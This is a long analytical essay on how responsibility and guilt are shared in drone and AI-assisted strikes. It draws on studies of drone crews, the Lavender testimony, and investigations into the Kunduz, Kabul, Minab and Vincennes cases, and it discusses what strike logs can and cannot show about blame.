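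*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a more recent review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, adds no new data on drone crews. It says Nelson and colleagues found PTSD in 8.2% of Army drone operators within 24 months, but that figure does not appear in Nelson's paper. The figure probably comes from Otto and Webber's study. According to UAS Vision's *UAS Pilots Have Same Mental Health Rates as Jet Pilots*, that study found at least one mental health problem of any kind in 8.2% of drone pilots and 6.0% of other pilots. The review also says Nelson's paper found differences between operators who carry out strikes and those who only watch, but Nelson and colleagues did not compare these groups. It cites an article about traumatised young people for a figure on how much combat intelligence coordinators see.

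Since 2013, the American diagnostic manual has counted seeing distressing images through electronic media as trauma if the exposure is part of a person's job, as Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues point out in *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*. Xue and colleagues nevertheless state that remote operators often fail to meet the definition of trauma required for a PTSD diagnosis, so their 2026 review is a poor guide to how many crew members are ill.

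### Guilt, pride and refusing to fire

PTSD questionnaires may miss much of what troubles drone crews. Norrholm and colleagues argue that many suffer from moral injury, which is lasting distress from having done, allowed or witnessed something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Someone who is mainly ashamed may not have enough of the other symptoms for a PTSD diagnosis. Norrholm and colleagues cite a study of 40 crew members in which 30% had some symptoms of PTSD but none had probable PTSD. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) found that the average depression and anxiety scores of 41 Israeli drone operators were below the diagnostic thresholds, but a few badly affected people would hardly change those averages.

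*Distance in War* (Campo, 2015) reports interviews with more than 100 American drone crew members who had killed someone with a drone's weapons. Nearly three-quarters described an emotional reaction to their first kill, and about a third described negative emotions. Nearly a quarter had both positive and negative feelings about the same strike, most often satisfaction at completing the mission or protecting troops on the ground, together with regret at taking a life. One person said, "I don't feel guilty about what I did", but would have preferred not to kill again.

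Crews felt most strongly about the troops on the ground, whom they had never met. Like the 2019 survey, this suggests that some of the distress is about deaths that crews failed to prevent. According to Norrholm and colleagues, drone pilots have described feeling guilty that they were safe at home and could not save soldiers who were calling for help. This guilt may be stronger because a pilot with a live picture and a missile seems able to intervene, even if the rules or the weather prevent it.

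Twenty-two crew members told Campo that they had received directions to attack but felt that something was wrong. They took time to understand the situation, then recommended or demanded something other than an immediate strike. All of them believed that firing without question would almost certainly have harmed civilians or caused other unintended damage. Campo did not check these accounts against mission records, and people like to remember having been right. The accounts still suggest that a good number of crew members saw themselves as responsible for a strike that someone else had ordered.

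About 4% of Campo's interviewees were so reluctant to kill that they tried to avoid it. Half of them told their commanders, who kept them away from missions likely to involve a strike. The others avoided such missions but hid this from their colleagues and superiors.

Peter Lee reached a similar view after interviewing 45 serving and 21 former crew members, and 24 spouses and partners. He writes in *The Psychologist* that crews were acutely aware of the implications of their actions, though he had assumed they must be morally disengaged from killing. Other accounts describe more detachment at the time. Michael Haas, a former US airman quoted in *The War You Never Leave* (2025), said that crews used colourful language to distance themselves from targets, and that he and others later struggled with numbness and guilt.

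These accounts may be skewed in different ways. Campo interviewed aircrew as an Air Force lieutenant colonel, and they may have wanted to seem serious and professional to him. Former operators who talk to reporters are free to criticise, but those who left unhappy may be more willing to talk. Jevglevskaja and Galliott, who analysed operators' published accounts, warn that personal testimony is subjective and needs context. Guilt appears in both Campo's interviews and the accounts given to reporters, so it is unlikely to be caused only by who was asking, but how common it is remains uncertain. Campo also had no comparable interviews with jet pilots or snipers, so he could not determine whether drone crews react more or less strongly than those groups.

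### Who in the crew did the killing?

A Predator or Reaper strike needs a crew of at least two. The pilot plans the attack, gets permission, positions the aircraft, and selects and releases the weapon. The sensor operator keeps the camera on the target, looks for bystanders who might be hurt, and if necessary aims a laser that guides the weapon. Both watch the impact on their own screens. Before the pilot releases the weapon, troops on the ground or intelligence analysts have identified the target, and a commander has authorised the attack.

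Norrholm and colleagues think that this arrangement can lead to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less responsible because others took part. The pilot can say that the commander made the decision, and the sensor operator can say that the pilot fired. The psychologist Albert Bandura described this as one way people disengage from their own moral standards.

Some crew members' accounts suggest that sharing the work does not always have this effect. One of Campo's interviewees began the story of a first strike with "We kill him", but the guilt became personal. The interviewee described thinking four days later about a child growing up without the father "that I had killed", and after about two weeks broke down and sought help. In the 2019 survey, more experiences of shared responsibility were associated with more PTSD.

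Norrholm's team describe a similar case, a Reaper sensor operator they call Tom, whom one of them treated. Tom watched a man for several weeks and then guided a missile to the man's house. The crew saw a wounded person run from the ruins carrying a small child who was not moving. Tom had not chosen the target or released the missile, but he suffered from excessive guilt and intrusive memories of the child, and he avoided children's birthday parties.

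Comparisons of whole groups of crew members have produced conflicting results. Norrholm and colleagues cite a survey of 254 airmen by Wayne Phelps, who thinks people feel more "ownership" of a death the more directly they took part. In their account, 73% of the airmen had deployed weapons and reported the most psychological trauma, compared with 11% who had assisted and 11% who had watched. These figures add up to 95%, so they appear to be shares of the whole sample. If most participants were pilots, the figures could reflect little more than the makeup of the sample. In a study by Bufford and others, the distressed group included more weapons-strike pilots but also more imagery analysts, who do not fire weapons. The healthy group included more sensor operators, even though they often guide the weapon.

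Repeatedly seeing a death may be enough to cause guilt. A woman whom Norrholm and colleagues call Jane spent six years investigating possible drone errors, which meant replaying footage of collisions and unintended deaths. She developed nightmares in which she was part of the events, and she felt significant guilt about them, although she had taken no part in the missions. When clinicians told her she had PTSD, she objected that she had only watched videos. Clinicians chose to publish Tom's and Jane's cases, so they don't establish how common such reactions are. Jane's case shows that how guilty someone feels can be a poor measure of how much they contributed to a death.

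What the crew knows about the person they kill may also matter. Phelps uses the term "target attractiveness" for the benefit that friendly forces and civilians would gain from someone's death. In his account, crews are less reluctant to kill a man they have watched planting bombs than one they know belongs to an armed group but have mostly seen playing with his children. The second man may be just as lawful a target. If Phelps is right, a crew's sense of having done wrong depends partly on what they happened to see on camera.

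### Does distance make killing easier?

An experiment with insects supports the older idea that distance makes killing less disturbing. Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, told American students they were testing a machine that crushed ladybugs. Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others operated it from another room, watching and listening over a video link. Both groups had to kill at least two of the ten insects and could then stop whenever they liked. The machine killed nothing, but 205 of the 215 students who began the task believed it did, and the analysis covered only them.

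Students in the other room reported less negative emotion than those beside the machine (an average of 5.1 compared with 5.9 on a 9-point scale), a small to moderate difference of 0.42 standard deviations. The remote students also killed slightly more insects beyond the required two (5.0 compared with 4.4), but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.19). In an earlier experiment with the same machine, by Rutchick and others, distance increased killing but did not reliably change negative emotion.

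Katz and colleagues think that distance increases killing indirectly, by reducing the bad feelings that would otherwise make people stop. Students who reported feeling less bad did kill more, but they rated their feelings only after they had finished, and someone who had just crushed ten ladybugs had a reason to say it was not upsetting. The questionnaire also had no question about how responsible students felt, and a person can feel calm about a killing and still accept full responsibility for it.

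In a smaller experiment, Petras, ten Oever and Jansma (*The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*, 2016) recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they responded to figures in a virtual desert, seen either from about two metres away or from high above. Half were told to shoot soldiers and spare civilians, and half only to detect the soldiers. The recordings suggested that people in the shooting group were less alert when they looked down from above. The signal the researchers had originally chosen as a sign of moral conflict also varied with distance, but it did so in both groups, so the experiment is better evidence about attention than about moral conflict.

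Distance may reduce feeling in the laboratory, but this would not contradict the drone crews' accounts, because the studies make different comparisons. Katz and colleagues compared the same act from near and far, while Campo had no group that had killed at close range. A drone pilot may feel terrible about killing and still feel less than a soldier who has killed someone with a knife.

Physical distance also differs from how distant someone feels. In the insect experiment, students in the other room felt further from the machine and the ladybugs, and those who felt further away felt less bad. A drone's camera can greatly reduce felt distance. Crews may follow someone for days or weeks, learning when he eats and who visits him, and then, after killing him, watch people collect his body. *The Distance Paradox*, an article about Reaper crews in a Royal Air Force journal, describes how this visual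 intimacy can make targets seem human again. Blair, a former Predator pilot, and House, a counsellor to drone crews, have called the attachment "cognitive combat intimacy". The students, by contrast, had only a few minutes with insects they knew nothing about. A jet pilot who bombs a building from high altitude may also know far less about the victims than a drone crew does, despite being much closer to them.

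When people are questioned also affects what they report. Katz and colleagues gave their questionnaire straight after the task. One of Campo's interviewees felt proud and excited after the first kill, but that wore off within a couple of days, and the one who broke down did so about two weeks after the strike. Anyone who interviewed them only on the first day might have concluded that remote killing had done them little harm. Watching a target for a long time and reflecting on the killing later can therefore undo some of the emotional protection that distance provides, though no experiment has varied how long people watch a target before they kill it.

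### Twenty seconds for a target

Software that nominates targets can remove the need to watch a person for a long time before a strike, while the operator remains far away. Six Israeli intelligence officers described something close to this in Abraham's investigation of Lavender, the software that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day, with "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Some of the officers said the check was often just to confirm that the target was a man. They also described pressure from superiors to produce more targets.

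Another officer said that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, that "the machine did it coldly", and that this made it easier. This could mean that the software spared officers some of the guilt of choosing whom to kill. But the officer also trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, so the remark may have been partly about keeping revenge out of the decision.

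The Israeli military rejects this account and says its analysts must examine each target independently. An officer may still have felt useless, but that is less of an excuse if the officer had a duty to examine each target and failed in it by approving each one in 20 seconds. If superiors demanded more targets than anyone could examine properly, they share the fault.

The officer who claimed to add nothing may have been right about their part in choosing the targets. A person who always follows the software's recommendations contributes 0% of the decision by Douer and Meyer's measure. But if that person can still refuse, they have more control than the measure suggests. The 22 drone crew members who held back from a strike used this power after taking time to form their own picture of what was happening. An officer with twenty seconds and a name on a list has little chance of sensing that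 something is wrong.

The Lavender testimony is much thinner than the evidence on drone crews. Abraham interviewed only six anonymous officers about the early part of one war, when the pace and the wish for revenge were probably at their height. These officers may have been unusually critical of the war or uneasy about their part in it, and such people might prefer to remember themselves as a mere stamp of approval. But admitting to approving deaths in seconds reflects badly on an officer, which gives the accounts some credibility.

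Devitt predicts that working with AI could make some operators feel detached from decisions in which they have little part, and others feel too responsible for a complex system that they only partly control. The Lavender officers sound more like the first group. They could still develop guilt later, as some drone crew members did. An officer who never saw the people on the list might still learn their names from a newspaper. The best way to find out whether they do develop guilt would be to follow such officers for several years, using the same questionnaires that Chappelle and colleagues gave to drone crews.

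### Drones that finish the attack themselves

Some Ukrainian attack drones use terminal guidance. The pilot finds a target on the video feed and locks the software onto it, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. There is little first-hand testimony about how far pilots feel responsible for these hits.

The studies of drone crews offer some clues, although Reaper crews work in safety and many Ukrainian pilots are in danger. A pilot who locks onto a soldier has seen and chosen that person, unlike an officer who approves a name from a list. But the hunt may last only minutes, which leaves less time for the familiarity that Reaper crews describe. If jamming cuts the video as well, the pilot also misses the last seconds before impact, when the target fills the screen. Another drone may film the result, and watching that footage could bring back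 some of the feeling the pilot avoided when the video cut out. How responsible the pilot feels may also depend on whether they could still have called off the attack after locking on. Once the link is lost, they can't call it off, even if they notice at the last moment that the soldier is surrendering.

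## How do armed forces work out who was at fault after a strike?

Someone who took part in a killing can describe it honestly and still be wrong about who was at fault. When a strike kills the wrong people, armed forces have several procedures for reconstructing what happened. These serve different purposes, and something a soldier admits freely in one may lead to a reprimand in another.

### Four procedures

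The United States publishes more about its procedures than most countries do, and its armed forces use four that matter here.

| Procedure | Purpose | Who runs it | Can its findings lead to punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After-action review | Help a unit do better next time | The unit's leader or a trainer | It is not meant for that, but no legal privilege protects what people say |
| Command investigation | Establish what happened and whether anyone broke the rules | An officer appointed by a commander | Yes |
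| Safety investigation | Prevent another accident | A safety board | No |
| Civilian-harm assessment | Decide whether a strike probably harmed civilians | Staff of the command responsible | Not directly, but it can prompt a command investigation |

US Army Regulation 15-6 governs the Army's command investigations. A commander appoints an officer, normally senior to anyone whose conduct is in doubt, and sets the questions the officer must answer. The officer collects documents, interviews witnesses and decides what most likely happened. The commander can then reprimand people or remove them from their posts. Sending someone to prison takes a court-martial, where prosecutors must prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt.

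Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the service may not use statements made under that promise to discipline anyone. Commanders who want evidence for discipline after an aircraft crash need a separate investigation to gather it. But safety boards deal mainly with accidents, and a strike does not usually count as one if the missile works as designed and hits the building its crew aimed at, even if that building turns out to be a hospital.

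In a civilian-harm assessment, staff compare their records of a strike with reports from relatives, journalists or monitoring groups, then decide whether the strike more likely than not harmed civilians. A finding of harm does not imply fault, because the laws of war permit some attacks that commanders expect to kill civilians. The finding may lead to a payment to the victims' family.

### The after-action review

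An after-action review is a structured discussion in which a unit learns by comparing what it planned with what happened. The US Army developed it for training in the 1970s and later used it in operations too. A unit might hold one after destroying a lorry near the front line and then learning that it was carrying furniture.

The leader starts by reviewing the plan, including what evidence the unit was supposed to have before firing. The group then reconstructs the events in order. The analyst might recall that the software labelled the lorry as military, and the sensor operator might recall that the load looked odd from the side. Next they discuss what went well or badly, and why. The sensor operator may have kept quiet because the label seemed conclusive. Finally, they agree on what to change, such as looking at the load from two angles before accepting a label.

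The leader of a review is supposed to ask questions instead of lecturing, and to let junior soldiers contradict senior ones. Reviews avoid blame because each participant knows only part of what happened, and the person who knows most about a mistake is often the one who made it. If they would lose a promotion by admitting it, they will probably keep quiet. Participants can still say "I accepted the label without looking", but the group then discusses why that seemed reasonable at the time, not what the person deserves.

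There is good evidence that such reviews improve performance. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found an average improvement of 0.67 standard deviations. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review* (2021), Keiser and Arthur combined 61 studies and found an average improvement of 0.79 standard deviations across several measures of training success. If people without reviews score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, the larger improvement would raise the average to about 58.

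In *After-Event Reviews* (2005), Ellis and Davidi tested the method on Israeli soldiers doing navigation exercises. Soldiers who reviewed both their successes and their failures improved more than those who reviewed only their failures. This suggests that armed forces may learn less if they examine a strike closely only when it has gone wrong.

The averages probably overstate what a review can do for a unit that launches missiles at distant buildings. Much of the research comes from training, where people find out how well they did. A navigator who gets lost soon finds out, but a strike unit may never learn who was inside the building. If the unit mistakenly believes it killed an enemy commander, it will review the strike as a success.

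The meta-analyses measured whether people learned and performed better, but no published study seems to have tested whether a review changes how much blame operators assign to themselves, their commander or their software. An operator may feel less at fault after hearing that the software misread the image, or more at fault after hearing that a colleague had doubts. Researchers could test this by asking each crew member to divide the blame before and after a review of the same simulated strike.

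### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. US Central Command, which oversaw American military operations in Afghanistan, published a redacted report of the command investigation in April 2016.

The intended target was a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized. The gunship's crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites, and a communications failure kept them from receiving updates in flight. They moved away from the city after what they believed was a missile attack, and from that distance their equipment placed the target's coordinates in an open field. They then searched for a building that matched the description they had heard over the radio, and settled on the hospital.

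When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, its equipment pointed to the correct building. The crew trusted the description instead, much as the crew of the USS Vincennes had rejected a correct identification by their ship's system. A minute before firing, the aircrew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had a list of protected sites that included the hospital, but did not notice the match. MSF phoned about 12 minutes into the attack, and commanders took another 17 minutes to realize the mistake.

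The investigators found that human errors, compounded by failures of procedure and equipment, had caused the attack. They also found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Sixteen people, including a general, faced administrative measures, but none faced a criminal trial. One officer lost his command, and others received reprimands, counselling or retraining.

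General Joseph Votel, who then led Central Command, said that the crew had not known they were firing on a hospital and that the term "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts. MSF considered the punishments inadequate and wanted an independent international inquiry. Its objection has some merit, because a military that investigates itself chooses which of its commanders' decisions to examine.

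### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had followed the car for about eight hours, believing that its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was preparing another attack. Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation. People watching the video had apparently mistaken water containers for explosives.

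General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 a "righteous strike". Reporters then traced the driver's movements and spoke to his family and colleagues, and on 17 September Central Command admitted that the strike had killed civilians. An after-action review held in the first days could have gone through every step properly and still started from a false account of whom the strike had killed.

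The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the case from outside the chain of command. He called the strike an honest mistake and found no violation of the law. He did find errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. A child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, although Said thought the child was easy to miss. He recommended that future strike teams include people whose job is to challenge the team's assumptions.

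Said left decisions about discipline to the commanders. They recommended none, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice in December. The Pentagon's spokesman described a breakdown in process and ruled out negligence, misconduct and poor leadership. The government also promised payments to the family.

Confirmation bias plausibly explains how eight hours of watching could make an innocent man look guiltier. But people designed the process that failed, and others decided it was good enough. If investigators rule out both negligence and poor leadership, nobody is left to answer for the failure. Talbert and Wolfendale's complaint about "honest errors" fits this case better than it fits Kunduz, where at least some officers faced consequences.

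Neither investigation attributed the choice of target to AI, but AI could make mistakes like these more or less likely. A program could have instantly compared the gunship's coordinates with the list of protected sites. But a program that labelled Ahmadi's car as suspicious on the first morning could have strengthened the belief that misled everyone for the rest of the day.

### Changes in civilian-harm policy

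The Kabul strike and newspaper investigations of earlier air wars led Austin to approve a plan for reducing civilian harm in August 2022. The plan put specialists in military commands and set up a centre to study civilian harm and advise on preventing it. A department-wide instruction in December 2023 set common rules for assessing and responding to harm, and required staff to pass on lessons even from lawful strikes.

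Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, reversed much of this. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), an NPR report, says he drastically scaled back the civilian-protection office soon after taking the job. Congress created that office by law, so Hegseth could shrink it but needs Congress to abolish it. He has more freedom to change the department's own rules. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), he had moved to repeal the civilian-protection requirements before the war with Iran began. The 2022 policy therefore remains partly in law, but with far fewer people to carry it out.

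### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab during morning lessons. The school taught both boys and girls, though early reports often called it a girls' school. Crust News gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Earlier figures from Iranian state media were higher.

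The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). The Defense Intelligence Agency's database still listed the school as part of the base about a decade after a wall separated them. According to Just Security, Central Command officers reportedly used this entry to set the missiles' coordinates without checking it against current images. After the first impact, the school's principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second missile hit.

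In Kunduz and Kabul, the people who fired had the target on camera. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates chosen in advance, and the sailors who launch it do not normally see the target. Whoever made the decisive mistake at Minab probably made it at a desk, hours or years before the launch.

The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site years before the strike, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected. Calling this human error is accurate but incomplete, since the analyst did the job correctly.

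### Did AI cause the Minab strike?

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how American forces relied on Maven in the campaign. According to The Decoder, the system included Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

The software may not have picked the school. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI or other data-processing tools were to blame, and that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the strike to people working with outdated information. Someone who saw only that information would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military.

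In September, Bloomberg published a fuller account from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that the officials listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline goes too far, because the officials described people relying too much on AI as one of several causes.

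According to a summary by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, carried by 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), this overreliance consisted of some Central Command staff expecting Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. If the officials are right, the staff made an omission error, because they took the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing was wrong. Most laboratory studies of automation bias examine the opposite case, where a machine gives people bad advice.

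Sources gave CNN a different account, The New Arab reports in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Three of them said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for the sake of "expediency".

How much blame the staff deserve depends on which account is right. If they dismissed a warning, they knew that the intelligence was old and took the risk anyway. If they were waiting for a warning that the software was never designed to give, they had misunderstood their tool, and how far that excuses them depends on what their trainers and the supplier had told them. The accounts could both be true if the alerts appeared in a different program from Maven or reached different people. In either case, no public evidence shows that AI mistook the school for a barracks, since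 the wrong label was in the database long before the war.

### Where the Minab inquiries stand

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. According to OPB, investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. Central Command received their findings in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the later delay was because the failures went back years and Central Command needed to examine them further. Yet by early July, the Pentagon had still not requested a review by the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose database contained the outdated entry.

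Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In June, senators drafted a defence bill that would withhold three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he gave them details of the strike (Bloomberg Government, *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike*, 2026). According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in mid-October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the findings would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Crust News adds that the investigation had been nearly finished for months.

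By then there were no public reports that anyone had lost a post or faced charges over the strike. President Trump at first blamed Iran. When reporters asked him in June whether he would hold anyone in his administration accountable, he answered, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty" (*Pentagon: Investigation into Strike on Iran Girls' School May Never Be Released*, an NBC News story reposted by Reader Supported News). Associated Press (2026) noted in July that the administration had not yet directly accepted blame.

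Outsiders have been quicker to assign fault. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch (2026) said that the US military had broken the laws of war and rejected the idea that the attack was just "a blameless mistake". In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the school had been targeted intentionally, but in the passage he quotes, the mission accuses the United States of "launching an indiscriminate attack". That charge concerns an attack that fails to distinguish civilians from military targets, and it does not require a wish to kill children. The mission reportedly thought that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence".

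The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible. The mission cannot prosecute anyone, so its finding mainly puts pressure on governments that can. The finding also shows how much depends on the mental state required for a war crime. After Kunduz, Votel treated a lack of intention as almost enough to rule out a war crime, whereas the mission treats not checking as potentially criminal. The mission's view would be far more demanding for officers who approve targets suggested by software.

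### Questions about AI that investigators may not ask

A command investigation can cover AI if the commander who orders it wants it to. The Minab investigators looked at whether software was to blame, and their interviews revealed what some staff expected Maven to do. A Lawfare article argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and lacks only the institutional commitment. This is largely true of investigations, since nothing in Regulation 15-6 prevents an officer from asking how a recommendation influenced an approval. But the standard questions concern people, orders, intelligence and weapons, and an officer who asks only those can easily leave the software unexamined.

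Investigators can easily overlook the question of what the approver would have decided without the software. Asking the approver afterwards is unreliable, and when software nominates the target, there is usually no earlier human judgment for comparison. System logs might show how long the approver looked at the screen, but they can't replace a judgment made before seeing the software's recommendation.

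Investigators also need to examine the officer's workload. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. An investigator can establish whether an approver had ten minutes or ten seconds for the target. It is harder to find out who set that pace and who cut the staff that used to do the checking. These people may be superiors of the commander who ordered the investigation, which makes the approver much more convenient to blame, much as Elish's moral crumple zone would predict.

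An officer investigating under Regulation 15-6 can order soldiers to cooperate but has little power over suppliers and cannot subpoena their engineers. In its statement about Maven, Palantir did not say what its staff told Central Command about the software's limits before the war, or whether anyone there asked. A contract could require the supplier to answer such questions after a strike, but without that requirement the investigator depends on the company's goodwill.

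Investigations also tend to examine one strike at a time, but faulty data or software can affect many. If one in 1,000 of the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran came from an outdated entry like the one for the school, that would be 13 mistakes. An investigator who asks only how the school was hit may never look for the other 12, and there may be no complaints about them if the buildings were empty or the witnesses died.

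Command investigations rarely cover strikes that nobody complains about or cases where an operator overrules the software, which makes it hard to know whether AI causes more mistakes than it prevents. If a targeting officer had looked at a recent photograph of Minab, seen the football pitch and taken the school off the list, there would have been no deaths to investigate, and the officer would probably have received no credit.

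## Do machine records of a strike improve accountability?

Software can record every strike, including uneventful ones and those where an officer overrules the machine, whereas investigators usually arrive after something has gone wrong. These records are called telemetry, which is data a system logs automatically about its own state, its outputs and its user's inputs. An AI-guided strike can leave far more telemetry than one planned with paper maps and telephone calls. But most of it concerns what people did at their screens, and blame depends largely on what they knew, why they acted and whether they could have refused.

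### What a strike log can contain

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor feed | What the camera or radar picked up | What anyone noticed in it |
| Software version and settings | Which program produced the advice | Whether the operator knew its weaknesses |
| Score | How strongly the software favoured a label | What the operator took the number to mean |
| Advice shown | What appeared on the screen, and when | Whether the operator read it |
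| Time on screen | How long a window stayed open | Where the operator was looking |
| Operator's input | Which buttons the operator pressed, and when | Why |
| Weapon release | When the weapon fired, and on whose command | Whether anyone had wanted to stop it |

A strike log should also include a history of changes to the software. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) explain that when an AI system gives bad advice in a bank or hospital, investigators need to know which version was live, which settings were active and who approved them. This information is often scattered across configuration files and email threads, so the paper proposes keeping approvals and waivers in the same tamper-evident record as the technical data. Targeting systems need the same kind of record. If an update on Monday lowers the score at which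 the system classifies a lorry as military, a log of Tuesday's strike that omits the update will hide the part played by whoever approved it.

Strike systems do not automatically record an officer's reasons, doubts or the pressure they were under. A voice recorder in the control room might catch a superior demanding more targets, but not if the demand came at a meeting the week before. The system could also make officers type a reason before approving a strike, but experience with online platforms suggests that many would write very little. EU law requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict someone's content. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined 25 of these statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. An officer with dozens of targets a day could easily settle on a stock phrase too.

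Typed reasons may also be untrue. Brandes tested automatic checks on invented decision records and points out that a false record passes all of them, because software can check whether someone filled in a field but not whether they meant what they wrote. He also argues for recording reasons at the time of the decision, since a reader cannot tell a reason supplied later from a rationalisation.

### Approval after 20 seconds

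Suppose an officer approves a strike on a lorry that turns out to carry furniture, and the log contains these entries:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Software version 4.3 labels the lorry as military, with a score of 0.87 |
| 14:02:12 | Advice to attack appears on the officer's screen |
| 14:02:15 | The officer opens the live video |
| 14:02:21 | The officer closes the live video |
| 14:02:32 | The officer presses "approve" |
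| 14:02:58 | The crew releases a missile |

The log shows that the software did not fire by itself. The officer can't truthfully claim that the software advised holding fire, or that its advice arrived after the approval. The officer also can't claim to have spent a minute examining the live video after the advice appeared.

Other explanations are possible. The officer may have been watching the same lorry on a colleague's screen for an hour and needed only to check that it had not moved. The officer may have pressed the button out of habit, or spent the 11 seconds after closing the video arguing with a superior who wanted the lorry destroyed. Or the officer may have read 0.87 as the probability that the lorry carried ammunition, when it measured only how closely the lorry resembled military vehicles in the software's training images. In that case, much of the fault might lie with whoever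 designed the display or trained the officer.

One quick approval is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose careless officers approve within 20 seconds 90% of the time and careful officers do so 30% of the time. An investigator who thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of carelessness, or odds of 1 to 4, should update as follows:

Odds after reading the log = 1/4 × 0.90/0.30 = 3/4

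That is a probability of about 43%. Three quick approvals would raise it to about 87% if they were independent, but they may not be. An officer who had studied a convoy all morning could have the same good reason for quickly approving strikes on three of its lorries.

Logs are more informative when they cover hundreds of decisions. If an officer takes 20 seconds over clear and doubtful targets alike and never disagrees with the software, it becomes much more likely that the officer is agreeing out of habit. Such logs would also provide the data for Douer and Meyer's measure of how much a person contributes.

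### What the tapes of the USS Vincennes showed

The USS Vincennes's attack on Iran Air Flight 655 is the best-known case in which recorded data contradicted a crew's account. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, said the plane had been outside its normal air corridor, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and diving at more than 500 miles an hour.

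The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his account with the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, which contradicted him on every point. Fogarty found that the plane was inside the corridor, at 10,000 feet and climbing, and flying at between 400 and 475 miles an hour.

Much of this evidence came from the ship. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the radar, command and weapons computers had stored on magnetic tape the signals they received and processed, which let investigators check the timing of each action. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily from take-off, as did data from a second American warship, the USS Sides. Without these records, an inquiry would have had very little evidence to weigh against the testimony of sailors who remembered a descent.

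The tapes could not show why the sailors believed the plane was descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sources Admit Humans to Blame in Iranair Downing*, officials told reporters before the inquiry's release that the computerized radar had apparently worked properly and that crewmen under stress in their first combat had misread it. Time put the same conclusion in its headline, *Blaming Men, Not Machines*.

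A later account suggests this division between men and machines is too simple. The ship's computer gave each aircraft a track number. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain asked about number 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. But the computer had switched the airliner to 4131, the number the Sides was using for it, and had given 4474 to an American navy jet, which was the aircraft descending. If this is right, the equipment worked as its designers intended and the sailor who answered may have read it correctly, yet the captain still got a false picture. A finding that a system "operated properly" therefore doesn't clear its designers of fault.

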